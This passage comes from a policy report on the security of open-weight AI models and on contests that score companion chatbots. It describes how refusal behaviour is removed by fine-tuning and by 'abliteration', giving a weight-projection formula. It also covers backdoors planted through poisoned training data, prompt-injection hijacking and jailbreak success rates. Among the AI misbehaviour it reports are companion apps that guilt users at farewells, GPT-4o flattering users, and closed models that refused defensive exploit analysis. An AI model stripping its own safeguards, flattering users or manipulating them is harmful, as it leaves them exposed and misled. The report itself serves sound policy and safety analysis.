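The second failure was a deliberate attack on xz, a file-compression tool whose single maintainer was overworked. A person or group using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions and became a co-maintainer, then added a backdoor to versions released in February and March 2024. The backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key take control of many Linux servers. Much of the malicious code was inside files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release packages but not in the public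 code repository, where a reviewer would normally look.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to xz and exposed the backdoor about five weeks after the first release containing it, when only a few versions of Linux, most of them experimental, included it.

Supporters of open code point out that Freund could investigate a program he had no part in writing. Critics can reply that the same openness let Jia Tan join the project, and that a less curious engineer might have ignored a half-second delay. Closed development doesn't prevent this kind of attack either. Hackers had broken into SolarWinds by September 2019, and early in 2020 they hid a backdoor in an update to its network-management software. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, and nobody announced the problem for about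 nine months.

### How quickly people find and fix flaws

In studies of larger samples, open-source software was repaired somewhat faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that open-source vendors released patches sooner than closed-source ones. Public disclosure of a flaw made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Google's Project Zero, a team that reports flaws to other developers with a 90-day deadline for fixing them, found that from 2019 to 2021 Linux developers took 25 days on average, compared with 69 for Apple and 83 for Microsoft. However, a Linux repair can take months to reach the phones that use Linux, because each manufacturer must distribute the new version.

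Other results are less favourable to open code. *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) compared 17 widely used programs and concluded that patching depended more on the vendor's policy than on whether the code was open. Ransbotham (2010) examined two years of alerts from intrusion-detection systems and found that attackers were more likely to exploit flaws in open-source software, and did so sooner. One would expect this if source code and published patches also help people write attacks.

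Evidence on how quickly people find flaws gives little support to the many-eyes claim. Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022) estimated that vulnerabilities in 11 popular open-source projects survived for more than four years on average. Anderson cites work by Eric Rescorla suggesting that finding flaws hardly reduces the number that remain. But Ozment and Schechter (2006) studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers regularly audit its code, and found that people reported fewer and fewer flaws in the original code over seven and a half years. Code does seem to become safer when people keep checking it.

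None of these studies compares the same program in open and closed form, which is the comparison Anderson wanted. On this evidence, the fourth premise is plausible for code with active maintainers and users who install updates, but weak for neglected code. Separate evidence is needed to support the premise for weights.

### Repairing code and recalling weights

A programmer repaired the Heartbleed bug by adding a check on the length of the message. A language model's weights contain no line that makes it explain how to make a poison, so a developer who wants to change such behaviour has to train the model further. That training may alter other behaviour, or suppress the fault only for questions like those in the training data.

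The developer also has to persuade people to use the new version. A company whose AI agent obeys instructions hidden in emails has a reason to update because it is the victim, but someone using a model to write malicious software has no reason to replace a copy that never refuses. The assumption in Anderson's model that people fix flaws when they find them therefore fails for deliberate misuse.

The developer of a closed model can withdraw it, though this may harm all its users. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. No developer can switch off a model for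 everyone who has downloaded it, which is a serious disadvantage if the model is dangerous but an advantage for a hospital that depends on it.

Users can also remove an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. This can work on closed models too. Qi and colleagues (2023) used ten harmful examples to undo much of the safety training in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. OpenAI can inspect the examples its customers submit and refuse to train on them, but a developer can't do this when people fine-tune an open model on their own computers.

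Another method, called abliteration, needs no retraining. The user records a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and calculates the average difference, which gives a direction associated with refusal. If *r* is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the user replaces each weight matrix *W* that could add to it with

*W* − *rr*ᵀ*W*.

The model can then no longer produce activity in that direction, and it seldom refuses, though it keeps most of its other abilities. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that users who run any open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards in ways like this. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June 2026.

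### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Researchers have tried to train models whose safeguards resist fine-tuning, but early claims of success were unreliable. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues found that small changes to an attack, such as shuffling the training examples, could defeat safeguards that had appeared to hold. The developers had tested their safeguards against attacks they chose themselves, a mistake that designers of image defences had also made.

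A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text that might help someone make biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining data. The filtering did not reduce the models' general abilities. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information given in the prompt or found with a search tool.

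Filtering depends on recognising every relevant document, and a mistake can be expensive to correct after training. Selective gradient masking (Shilov and colleagues, 2025) is meant to confine unwanted knowledge to a few of the model's parameters, which the developer deletes before release. In experiments with a small model, recovering the knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after an earlier erasure method. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has mentioned research by his company and AE Studio on modular training as another possible way to make open weights safer.

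These methods are better suited to preventing misuse in biology than in hacking. A developer can remove most virology knowledge from a programming assistant without making it much worse at programming, but a model that can repair a buffer overflow can usually exploit one too. The experiments also used models far smaller than the leading ones. They show that safeguards can make misuse harder, but a determined attacker with good data may still succeed.

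### Are open models easier to hijack?

An agent that obeys a stranger's hidden instructions endangers its own user, so the user and the developer both want the flaw fixed. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that agents using R1-0528, the most secure of three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using leading US models. Under a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models.

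OpenAI's open-weight model in the test, gpt-oss, resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. The results may therefore not be evidence against openness, even though DeepSeek's models have open weights and most of the US models tested were closed.

CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 suggests the same. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks and chose the best one for each combination of four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instructions (emails, calendar events and documents). None succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open models but fewer than the closed US ones. This second test gives a rough ranking at best, because it covered only one task and one hiding place, with five runs.

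Closed models also differ greatly. In the later Gray Swan contest, participants hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro 17 times as often per attempt as Claude Opus 4.5. If open and closed models both range from very weak to fairly strong, the developer's training effort probably explains more of the variation than the decision to publish the weights.

The remaining gap between GLM-5.2 and the closed models is hard to interpret because CAISI tested them in different conditions. The closed models had system-level safeguards, such as separate programs that screen for dangerous content, while the open ones had only the safeguards they learned in training. CAISI chose this set-up to match how people would use each model. A company that runs GLM-5.2 could add screening programs, and combining several defences worked well in LLMail-Inject. A fairer test of openness would compare the same model on its developer's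 service and on a user's machine.

Having the weights may also help attackers design better attacks, as it helped Athalye and Carlini defeat TSAIL's image defence. Attackers can use similar methods to search for text that hijacks a language model. CAISI's figures do not isolate the effect of having the weights.

Outsiders find faults in open models that their developers missed or did not disclose. According to the Manhattan Institute, the security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws if the request mentioned topics politically sensitive in China. This supports the part of the many-eyes claim that says outsiders will find faults, but fixing them is harder. CrowdStrike could warn users, but it couldn't send DeepSeek a corrected line of code, and nobody can read the weights to check for other triggers. Research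 by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute found that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can plant a backdoor.

### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what is already possible with closed models or existing technology such as web search. A model that can help with a cyberattack may add little risk, because attackers already have other tools. They recommend describing a specific threat, then the existing risk and defences, before looking for evidence that the open model makes things worse. An assessor should also consider how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, and state what remains uncertain. Most of the earlier misuse studies they reviewed had skipped some of these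 steps.

Whether published code and weights are safer than closed ones depends heavily on what is being compared. In July 2026, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model has to turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. The institutes also tested the model on a simulated break-in to a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

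| Kimi K3 compared with | Results | Implied marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| An unskilled attacker without AI | K3 completed the whole break-in once in ten attempts | Large |
| GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download | 32% against 24% on ExploitBench; step 17 against step 11 of the break-in | Moderate |
| The best US models with system safeguards off | Full control of the target in none of 41 tasks, against 20 on average; step 17 against step 28.5 | None |
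| The same US models as the public can use them | K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks; the public US models have extra safeguards | Depends on how often those safeguards stop an attacker |

The third comparison helps show which country has the best technology, but it is a poor measure of the danger of release, since most criminals cannot use the US models with their safeguards off. The first comparison probably exaggerates the danger, because the simulated network had no active defenders and an unskilled attacker could already have downloaded GLM-5.2.

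Comparing each model only with the last open one lets moderate increases in capability add up. In the simulated break-in, Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2. Two more releases with the same gain would match the best US models of July 2026, and a reviewer who compared each release only with the one before would have approved all three as moderate increases. OpenAI made a similar comparison before it released gpt-oss in 2025. It fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that the result fell short of its own closed model o3 and only slightly exceeded other open models in biology. That was a reasonable argument for one release, and an honest test of the modified model, but the baseline will keep rising as developers repeat the argument.

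Withholding a model adds protection only until others publish a similar one. The Manhattan Institute cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the best open Chinese models trail the closed frontier on cyber tasks by four to seven months. CAISI put the general US lead over China at roughly eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4. A delay of a few months has little value unless defenders use it to repair software.

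### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 approached the performance of leading US models, and American officials began to discuss restrictions on Chinese open weights. On 24 July, companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". By early August it had 235 corporate signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

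The signatories accept that open weights are risky because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many independent researchers will find weaknesses and develop safeguards. Closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

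That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that distributes models, and Hugging Face's staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, according to the Manhattan Institute, so the staff used GLM-5.2 on their own servers. GLM-5.2 had never refused to help develop an exploit in CAISI's tests, so the weak safeguards that helped Hugging Face would also help a criminal.

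Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes it as the most prominent holdout. In a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition without stopping criminals. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, as well as tighter controls on chip exports to China and measures against industrial-scale distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another.

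Amodei disagrees with the letter mainly about premise 4. He considers it at least as likely that broad access will help attackers more than defenders, and gives biology as an example. A capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly from widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. This is a forecast, and Amodei says that testing should settle such questions. But the letter offers no comparable account of how open weights would help defenders against a virus. Its argument is much stronger for software, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair a flaw before attackers exploit it.

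OpenAI's position was less clear. Shortly before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open weights. A spokesperson said OpenAI supported open source within a national framework, but the company had not explained how the framework would work. OpenAI then signed the letter, as did Google. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that all three still depend on selling access to closed models.

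Both sides have a financial reason to exaggerate. Rules that burden open models would help Anthropic's business, and every company that runs an open model needs chips like those Nvidia sells. Their stated positions are closer than the publicity suggested, since neither wants a ban. They differ mainly on when a regulator should act. The letter calls for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for evidence of harm may be acceptable for a hosted model, because the company can change it afterwards, but by then nobody could withdraw open weights.

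### Restrictions and conditional release

Governments had settled little by the autumn. The US Treasury secretary had threatened sanctions on Chinese developers of open models, and the Commerce Department had earlier considered requiring American companies to get licences to use those developers' models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a version of a state bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a version without that requirement. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers ask in *Where the Weight Lies* (2026) whether a government could even implement a ban on open weights.

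China has proposed export controls on AI models that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, have two trillion or more parameters, or rank in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The draft rules are open for comment until 15 November 2026. The leaderboard criterion would give developers near the top a reason to score slightly worse. Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that weights already public would reportedly be exempt, as would access through websites and apps. The commerce ministry has promised to clear open-source technology immediately once a developer files for it, so the rules might require little more than registration for such technology.

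American AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours more competition in AI, proposes granting it on the condition that they release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. A schedule would help developers who now turn to Chinese models because they cannot predict the next American release. It would also let a company give defenders early access, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive work.

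The model must be good enough to draw users away from Chinese alternatives yet add little to what attackers can already do. The think tank believes such models exist but admits the range is narrow. A fixed date would also pressure evaluators to approve a doubtful model.

An evaluation before an open release would have to test the model after a skilled team had tried to make it dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because somebody will probably publish a version like that soon after the release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did not include versions with the safeguards removed, so CAISI describes its misuse results as a lower bound.

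## Contests to build conversational companions

An AI companion is a conversational system designed or used for a continuing personal relationship. It can harm its user without any attacker, for example by agreeing with a delusion or by making the user feel guilty for leaving. A contest to build one needs a score, and the easiest things to measure are whether people liked the conversation and how long they stayed. Amazon's Alexa Prize, the academic contest ConvAI2 and the Chai Prize all used such measures.

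### The Alexa Prize

In 2016 Amazon started the Alexa Prize, a contest for university teams to build "socialbots" that chat by voice about subjects such as sport, films and politics. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018) describes the first contest. Amazon selected the teams, so the contest was only partly open. Customers who said "Alexa, let's chat" reached one of the bots at random and did not learn which. They could not build a relationship with a particular bot, so the contest tested sustained conversation more than companionship.

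At the end of the conversation, Alexa asked, "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" and customers answered with a rating from one to five. Ratings were optional, as *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020) points out, so the average may not include customers who left annoyed.

Amazon also offered a $1 million research grant for reaching a much harder goal. According to Amazon Science, the company's research site, judges in the final had to give a bot at least 4.0 out of 5 and find that two thirds of their conversations stayed coherent and engaging for 20 minutes. No team had managed this by the end of the fifth contest in 2023. Emory University came closest on the score, with 3.81 in 2020, according to *Emory University Wins Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge*. The median ordinary conversation with one of that year's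 finalists lasted only 2 minutes 16 seconds.

The best results with ordinary customers were as follows. Only one conversation in ten lasted longer than the time in the last column.

| Contest final | Best average rating over seven days | Longest 90th-percentile conversation |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 3.71 | 14 min 19 s |
| 2021 | 3.56 | 12 min 7 s |
| 2023 | 3.50 | 9 min 8 s |

*Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems*, by Gabriel, Liu and colleagues, reports the 2020 figures, and *Advancing open domain dialog* reports those for 2023. The scores fell even though the 2023 teams had much larger language models. This doesn't prove that the bots got worse. Many people were stuck at home in the spring of 2020, and by 2023 users may have compared socialbots with ChatGPT. Ratings depend on what users expect, so they are a poor measure of progress over several years.

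In the first contest, every team built its own infrastructure. Amazon then created CoBot, a shared toolkit for running and testing bots, to give teams more time for research (*Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems*, 2018). *Advancing Open Domain Dialog* (Johnston, Flagg and colleagues, 2023) estimates that faster deployment in a later version of CoBot saved the teams 195 days of development time in one contest. The AIxCC finalists, who each wrote their own tools for the same routine tasks, could have benefited from a similar toolkit. However, if a shared filter for offensive language misses a phrase, every bot that relies on it may miss the phrase too.

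Teams published papers on their systems after each contest, and later entrants used those papers. In 2020, for example, Stanford's team adapted a classifier that Gunrock, an earlier winner, had used to recognise whether a speaker was asking a question, giving an opinion and so on. Amazon also published Topical-Chat, a set of more than 10,000 conversations between people.

Safety was a condition of taking part but earned no points. Bots had to pass a test on sensitive topics before Amazon's customers could use them. When Amazon caught a bot giving an offensive reply in the first contest, it took the bot offline for at least six hours. Teams therefore had a strong reason to avoid swearing and hate speech, but little reason to find out whether a conversation had been good for the customer.

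### ConvAI2

ConvAI2, a text-based contest held in 2018, had 23 entrants. Its training data came from conversations between pairs of paid workers. Each worker received a short profile of an invented person, with lines such as "I like to ski", and played that person while getting to know the other worker. The bots had to do the same.

*The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (2019) explains that the organisers scored entries automatically on hidden conversations, then had paid workers and volunteers talk to the bots. The automatic measures tested how well a model predicted a person's next words, how often it picked the real reply from a list, and how many words its own reply shared with the real one.

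Hugging Face won the automatic part by a wide margin. The human judges ranked it second, behind Lost in Conversation, which won the grand prize. One likely reason for the difference is that the automatic measures compare each reply with the one a person gave. If someone mentions a skiing holiday, "Where did you go?" and "I'd be terrified" are both reasonable answers, but they share no words.

*TransferTransfo* (2019), which describes Hugging Face's entry, says the judges graded fluency, consistency and engagingness, and tried to pick out the bot's profile from two possibilities. The consistency grade and the profile question tested, in a small way, whether a bot kept to its character. None of the four measures covered safety, and a short chat with a stranger could not show how a bot would behave after a month.

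ConvAI2 was the most open of the three contests. The organisers planned to publish the data, the evaluation code, some baseline models and the winning model, so that anyone could repeat the tests or start from the winner.

### The Chai Prize and Chaiverse

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to characters that other users have created. In August 2023 it announced a $1 million competition for language models "evaluated by real user engagement" (Chai Research, *Chai Prize*, 2023). The figures for the app and the contest are the company's own claims.

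Chai Research's *Chai Guanaco* describes how the early contest worked. A developer uploaded a model based on GPT-J, a small open model, and sent Chai the model's address. If the model passed an automatic "safety + integrity checker", Chai served it to the app's users. Their ratings determined the model's place on the leaderboard, and the developer could download their comments and conversations.

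Chai later called the platform Chaiverse and had users choose between two models' replies, as Chatbot Arena does. Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, told the Latent Space podcast in *Outlasting Noam Shazeer* that about 5,000 responses were enough to rank a model. This took roughly three hours, whereas measuring how many users came back after 30 days took a month, so Chai's own small team could test at least 100 models a week.

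The scoring rules were less settled than in most contests. Safety CLI's changelog for the contest software shows that the ranking shifted between users' thumbs-up ratings and automatic tests of the models. Chai Research's rules allowed it to change the measure mid-season if most participants agreed. The company's main goal was user engagement, which its paper *CHAIVERSE* (2024) calls its "north-star metric" and measures by time spent in the app. The paper claims that the contest's best models, used together, raised engagement after 30 days by 68 per cent compared with GPT-3.5. Chai's in-house models had already raised it by 20 per cent, so the contest models improved on them by 40 per cent.

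Entrants could choose to publish their code under an open-source licence. The rules barred them from sharing it privately with other teams, so rivals could not pool secret methods as they did in the Netflix Prize. Winners had to give Chai their code and a permanent licence to use it. Chai offered some past winners' solutions for download, according to Chai Research's *Chaiverse*, but only Chai was guaranteed access to every winning program.

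In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, a paper from Chai, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) state that the company released models, code and 50 million partial conversations stripped of users' names and similar details. Such data are useful to researchers, but people tell a companion chatbot things that could identify them even without a name.

### How Chai measured safety

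As in the Alexa Prize, a model had to pass a safety check to enter, and being safer than the check required earned nothing directly. Beauchamp said that within a month Chai no longer needed one of its safety tests because its models passed it. He also said he could make any model 20 per cent "funnier" by training it to swear, which shows how easily a model can gain votes without becoming a better companion.

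In *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) measured safety as the proportion of words in conversations that appeared on a list covering hate, self-harm, sex and violence. The proportion fell after several updates, and they concluded that the model was safe to use. But this measure cannot distinguish a bot that encourages suicide from one that talks somebody out of it, and the second may well use more of the listed words.

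Another Chai paper, *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk et al., 2023), compared five models on new users. A separate program estimated how likely each model's replies were to be free of toxic language.

| Model | Safety score | Gain in users returning after 30 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained on novels | 50.5% | Baseline |
| Also trained on safer literature | 60.0% | 13.7% |
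| Also trained on users' corrections, with unsafe ones removed | 70.2% | 20.6% |
| Also trained on all users' corrections | 45.7% | 27.6% |
| Same model as above, with a filter for unsafe messages | 62.2% | 34.5% |

The researchers concluded that moderation can please users, and the filter's effect supports that conclusion. But a contest scored on user retention would have ranked the least safe model above the safest. The paper does not report the number of users in each group or margins of error, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

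### How time spent can reward dependence

Irvine and colleagues trained a "reward model" to predict which replies would keep people talking. In one version, they labelled reply *i* as follows:

*yᵢ* = 1 if the user sent at least *K* more messages after it, and 0 otherwise.

The chatbot then wrote several possible replies to each message, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted score. The paper reports that this made conversations up to 70 per cent longer and increased the number of returning users by more than 30 per cent.

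Suppose a woman writes at midnight that she has quarrelled with her sister. The bot advises her to get some sleep and ring her sister in the morning, so she closes the app and does that. With *K* = 1, the reply counts as a failure. If the bot had taken her side and asked what else her sister had done, she would probably have kept typing, and the reply would have counted as a success. The system can therefore learn to keep people from leaving even if nobody at the company wants it to.

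Ratings can do similar damage. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. The update did well in OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway.

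Goedecke argues in *The case for regulating AI companions* that this was more than a mistake, because a company that sells to the general public profits from a flattering model. That is a guess about motives, and OpenAI did withdraw the update, but only after its users had approved of it in a trial much like the ones Chai used to rank models.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found the same preference in two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who got flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again, so a contest based on ratings would have rewarded the model that gave worse advice.

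People may also stay longer without enjoying it. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 farewells by users of six popular companion apps. The apps answered roughly two fifths of these with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the increase better than enjoyment did.

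### What longer use does to people

It is harder to show that companions make people lonelier or more dependent. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and spent less time with others. But participants chose how much to use it beyond a minimum, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

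Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the design of the companion itself. In trials with 3,532 people, they varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user. A moderately strong version was the most appealing, but a month of use brought no discernible benefit to people's emotional or social health. Companions can help over shorter periods. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), another study by De Freitas and colleagues, found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person. A contest that stopped after one conversation would measure that relief but not the effects of a month's use.

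### The death in Belgium

In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after about six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a character on Chai. His widow, who showed the newspaper some of the messages, said he had already become extremely anxious about climate change. She believed he would still be alive without the chatbot.

The reports established that he had used the app heavily and had discussed suicide with the character, but not that the chatbot caused his death. A few published messages cannot show what would have happened without it. The *Chai AI* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, a weak source, states that Belgian authorities opened an investigation into the company in July 2024, but gives no outcome. After the death, Chai said it had added a message directing users to sources of help when they discussed suicide. The contest began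 several months later, so none of its entries was involved.

### Testing a companion for robustness

A contest for robust companions would have to test much longer conversations than ConvAI2 did. Beauchamp says that a typical session on Chai lasts 90 minutes, in which a user sends about 150 messages. If a companion gives a dangerous reply once in 1,000 messages, and each reply is independent, the chance of at least one in such a session is

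1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰ ≈ 14 per cent.

After 30 sessions, the risk is about 99 per cent. The true risk may rise during a conversation, because models can drift away from their instructions. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found significant drift within eight rounds. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Spiral-Bench, a public benchmark by Sam Paech, has one model play a suggestible user for 20 turns and checks whether the other feeds the user's delusions. The benchmark is a useful start, but its conversations are much shorter than a session on Chai.

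How a bot treats users in crisis needs a separate test, because there are too few of them to affect an average rating. If an update seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial on 10,000 people would have a 37 per cent chance of harming nobody. Organisers also cannot ethically put an untested bot in front of suicidal people. VERA-MH, an open-source evaluation from the mental health company Spring Health, instead uses simulated users at risk of suicide, and a second model judges the bot's replies against clinical criteria. The risk may be easier to recognise in simulated users than in real ones, who often hint at what they mean, so clinicians would need to check both the scripts and the judgements.

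An average can also hide how companions treat minors. Beauchamp recalled looking, early in Chai's history, for a persona that teenagers would want to talk to. In 2025, testers from Common Sense Media, an American children's charity, posed as teenagers on Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. They easily obtained sexual conversations and dangerous advice, and the charity recommended that nobody under 18 use such companions. A contest could run similar tests on every entry, including cases where the user gives a false age and later mentions school.

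Some users will try to change a companion's personality. That can be harmless, as when someone asks for a more sarcastic friend, so a test should check whether the companion stays within its limits after such a change. HumaneBench, a set of 800 scenarios, includes a version that instructs the model to disregard the user's wellbeing, and most models in its first results behaved harmfully under that instruction. The instruction was fixed in advance, so a stricter test would pay people to invent new ones, as Gray Swan does in its contests on AI agents.

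The last condition is stability across updates, because a companion's personality can change while its name stays the same, as GPT-4o's did. Consistency can be harder to ensure when a companion combines several models. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) describes a Chai chatbot that combined three, and Beauchamp explained that the simplest form of blending picks a model at random for each reply. Three models that each pass a test separately could still make an inconsistent companion together, so organisers would have to test the combination and retest it whenever a developer replaced one of the models.

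Each of these benchmarks covers part of the problem, but none measures how a companion affects its user's life. A trial could measure this with methods Chai already uses. *Blending Is All You Need* reports assigning at least 10,000 users to each system and following them for 30 days, far more users than Fang and colleagues had. Chai measured whether those users came back, and with their consent it could also have asked how lonely they were and how often they had seen their friends.

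## When an AI companion should be released openly

On 13 February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The company had built it as a general assistant, but some people used it as a companion, and a few thousand have asked OpenAI to publish its weights so they can keep using it. Nobody can take weights back once they are public, so a developer has to decide before releasing them whether the benefit to such users justifies the risk.

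### The campaign for GPT-4o's weights

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers within days because so many people protested. That October, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a livestream that the company had "no plans to sunset 4o", though he would not promise to keep it for ever (OpenAI, 2025). On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model 15 days later. It said that newer models now offered the warmth people had liked, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

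That small share amounts to 800,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026). The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) objects that most of the 800 million had free accounts and could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, for example, those 800,000 people would be 2 per cent of the users who had the choice.

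By 11 October 2026, 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT, according to ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Petitions to release the model's weights have attracted far fewer signatures. Damore's *Open Source GPT-4o* (2025) had 1,966 in May 2026. *Save GPT-4o*, which asks for a non-commercial research licence, had 472 in October, and Foster's *OpenAI*, which also covers GPT-5.1, had 255 in May. Even if nobody signed more than one of these three, they represent about 2,700 people, a ninth as many as signed the petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Most supporters therefore seem to want OpenAI to keep running the model rather than release its weights.

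Damore describes GPT-4o as assistive technology for people who are neurodivergent or grieving, and collects accounts of it calming them during panic attacks or helping them write again. The #keep4o movement surveyed 604 users, and 47 per cent of those who relied on the model as an accessibility aid said their therapists viewed this positively. These reports deserve attention, but campaigners ran the survey, and people whom the model had harmed were less likely to answer it. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week of the first withdrawal and found that 22 per cent described GPT-4o as a companion, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion* (2026). This measures attachment among people who posted about the withdrawal, not among users in general.

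OpenAI has not publicly explained why it keeps the weights private. Early in 2025, its product chief said it was considering releasing older models, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman*. In OpenAI's October livestream, Altman was asked about the original GPT-4, an earlier model. He said the company might release such models as "museum artifacts someday", but that GPT-4 was too big and not good enough to be useful. OpenAI signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry letter of July 2026, so it does not oppose open weights in general. That month, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights organisation asked it to release the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, or at least to promise not to delete it. ITHome reports that OpenAI has not replied.

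### Continuity when a company withdraws a model

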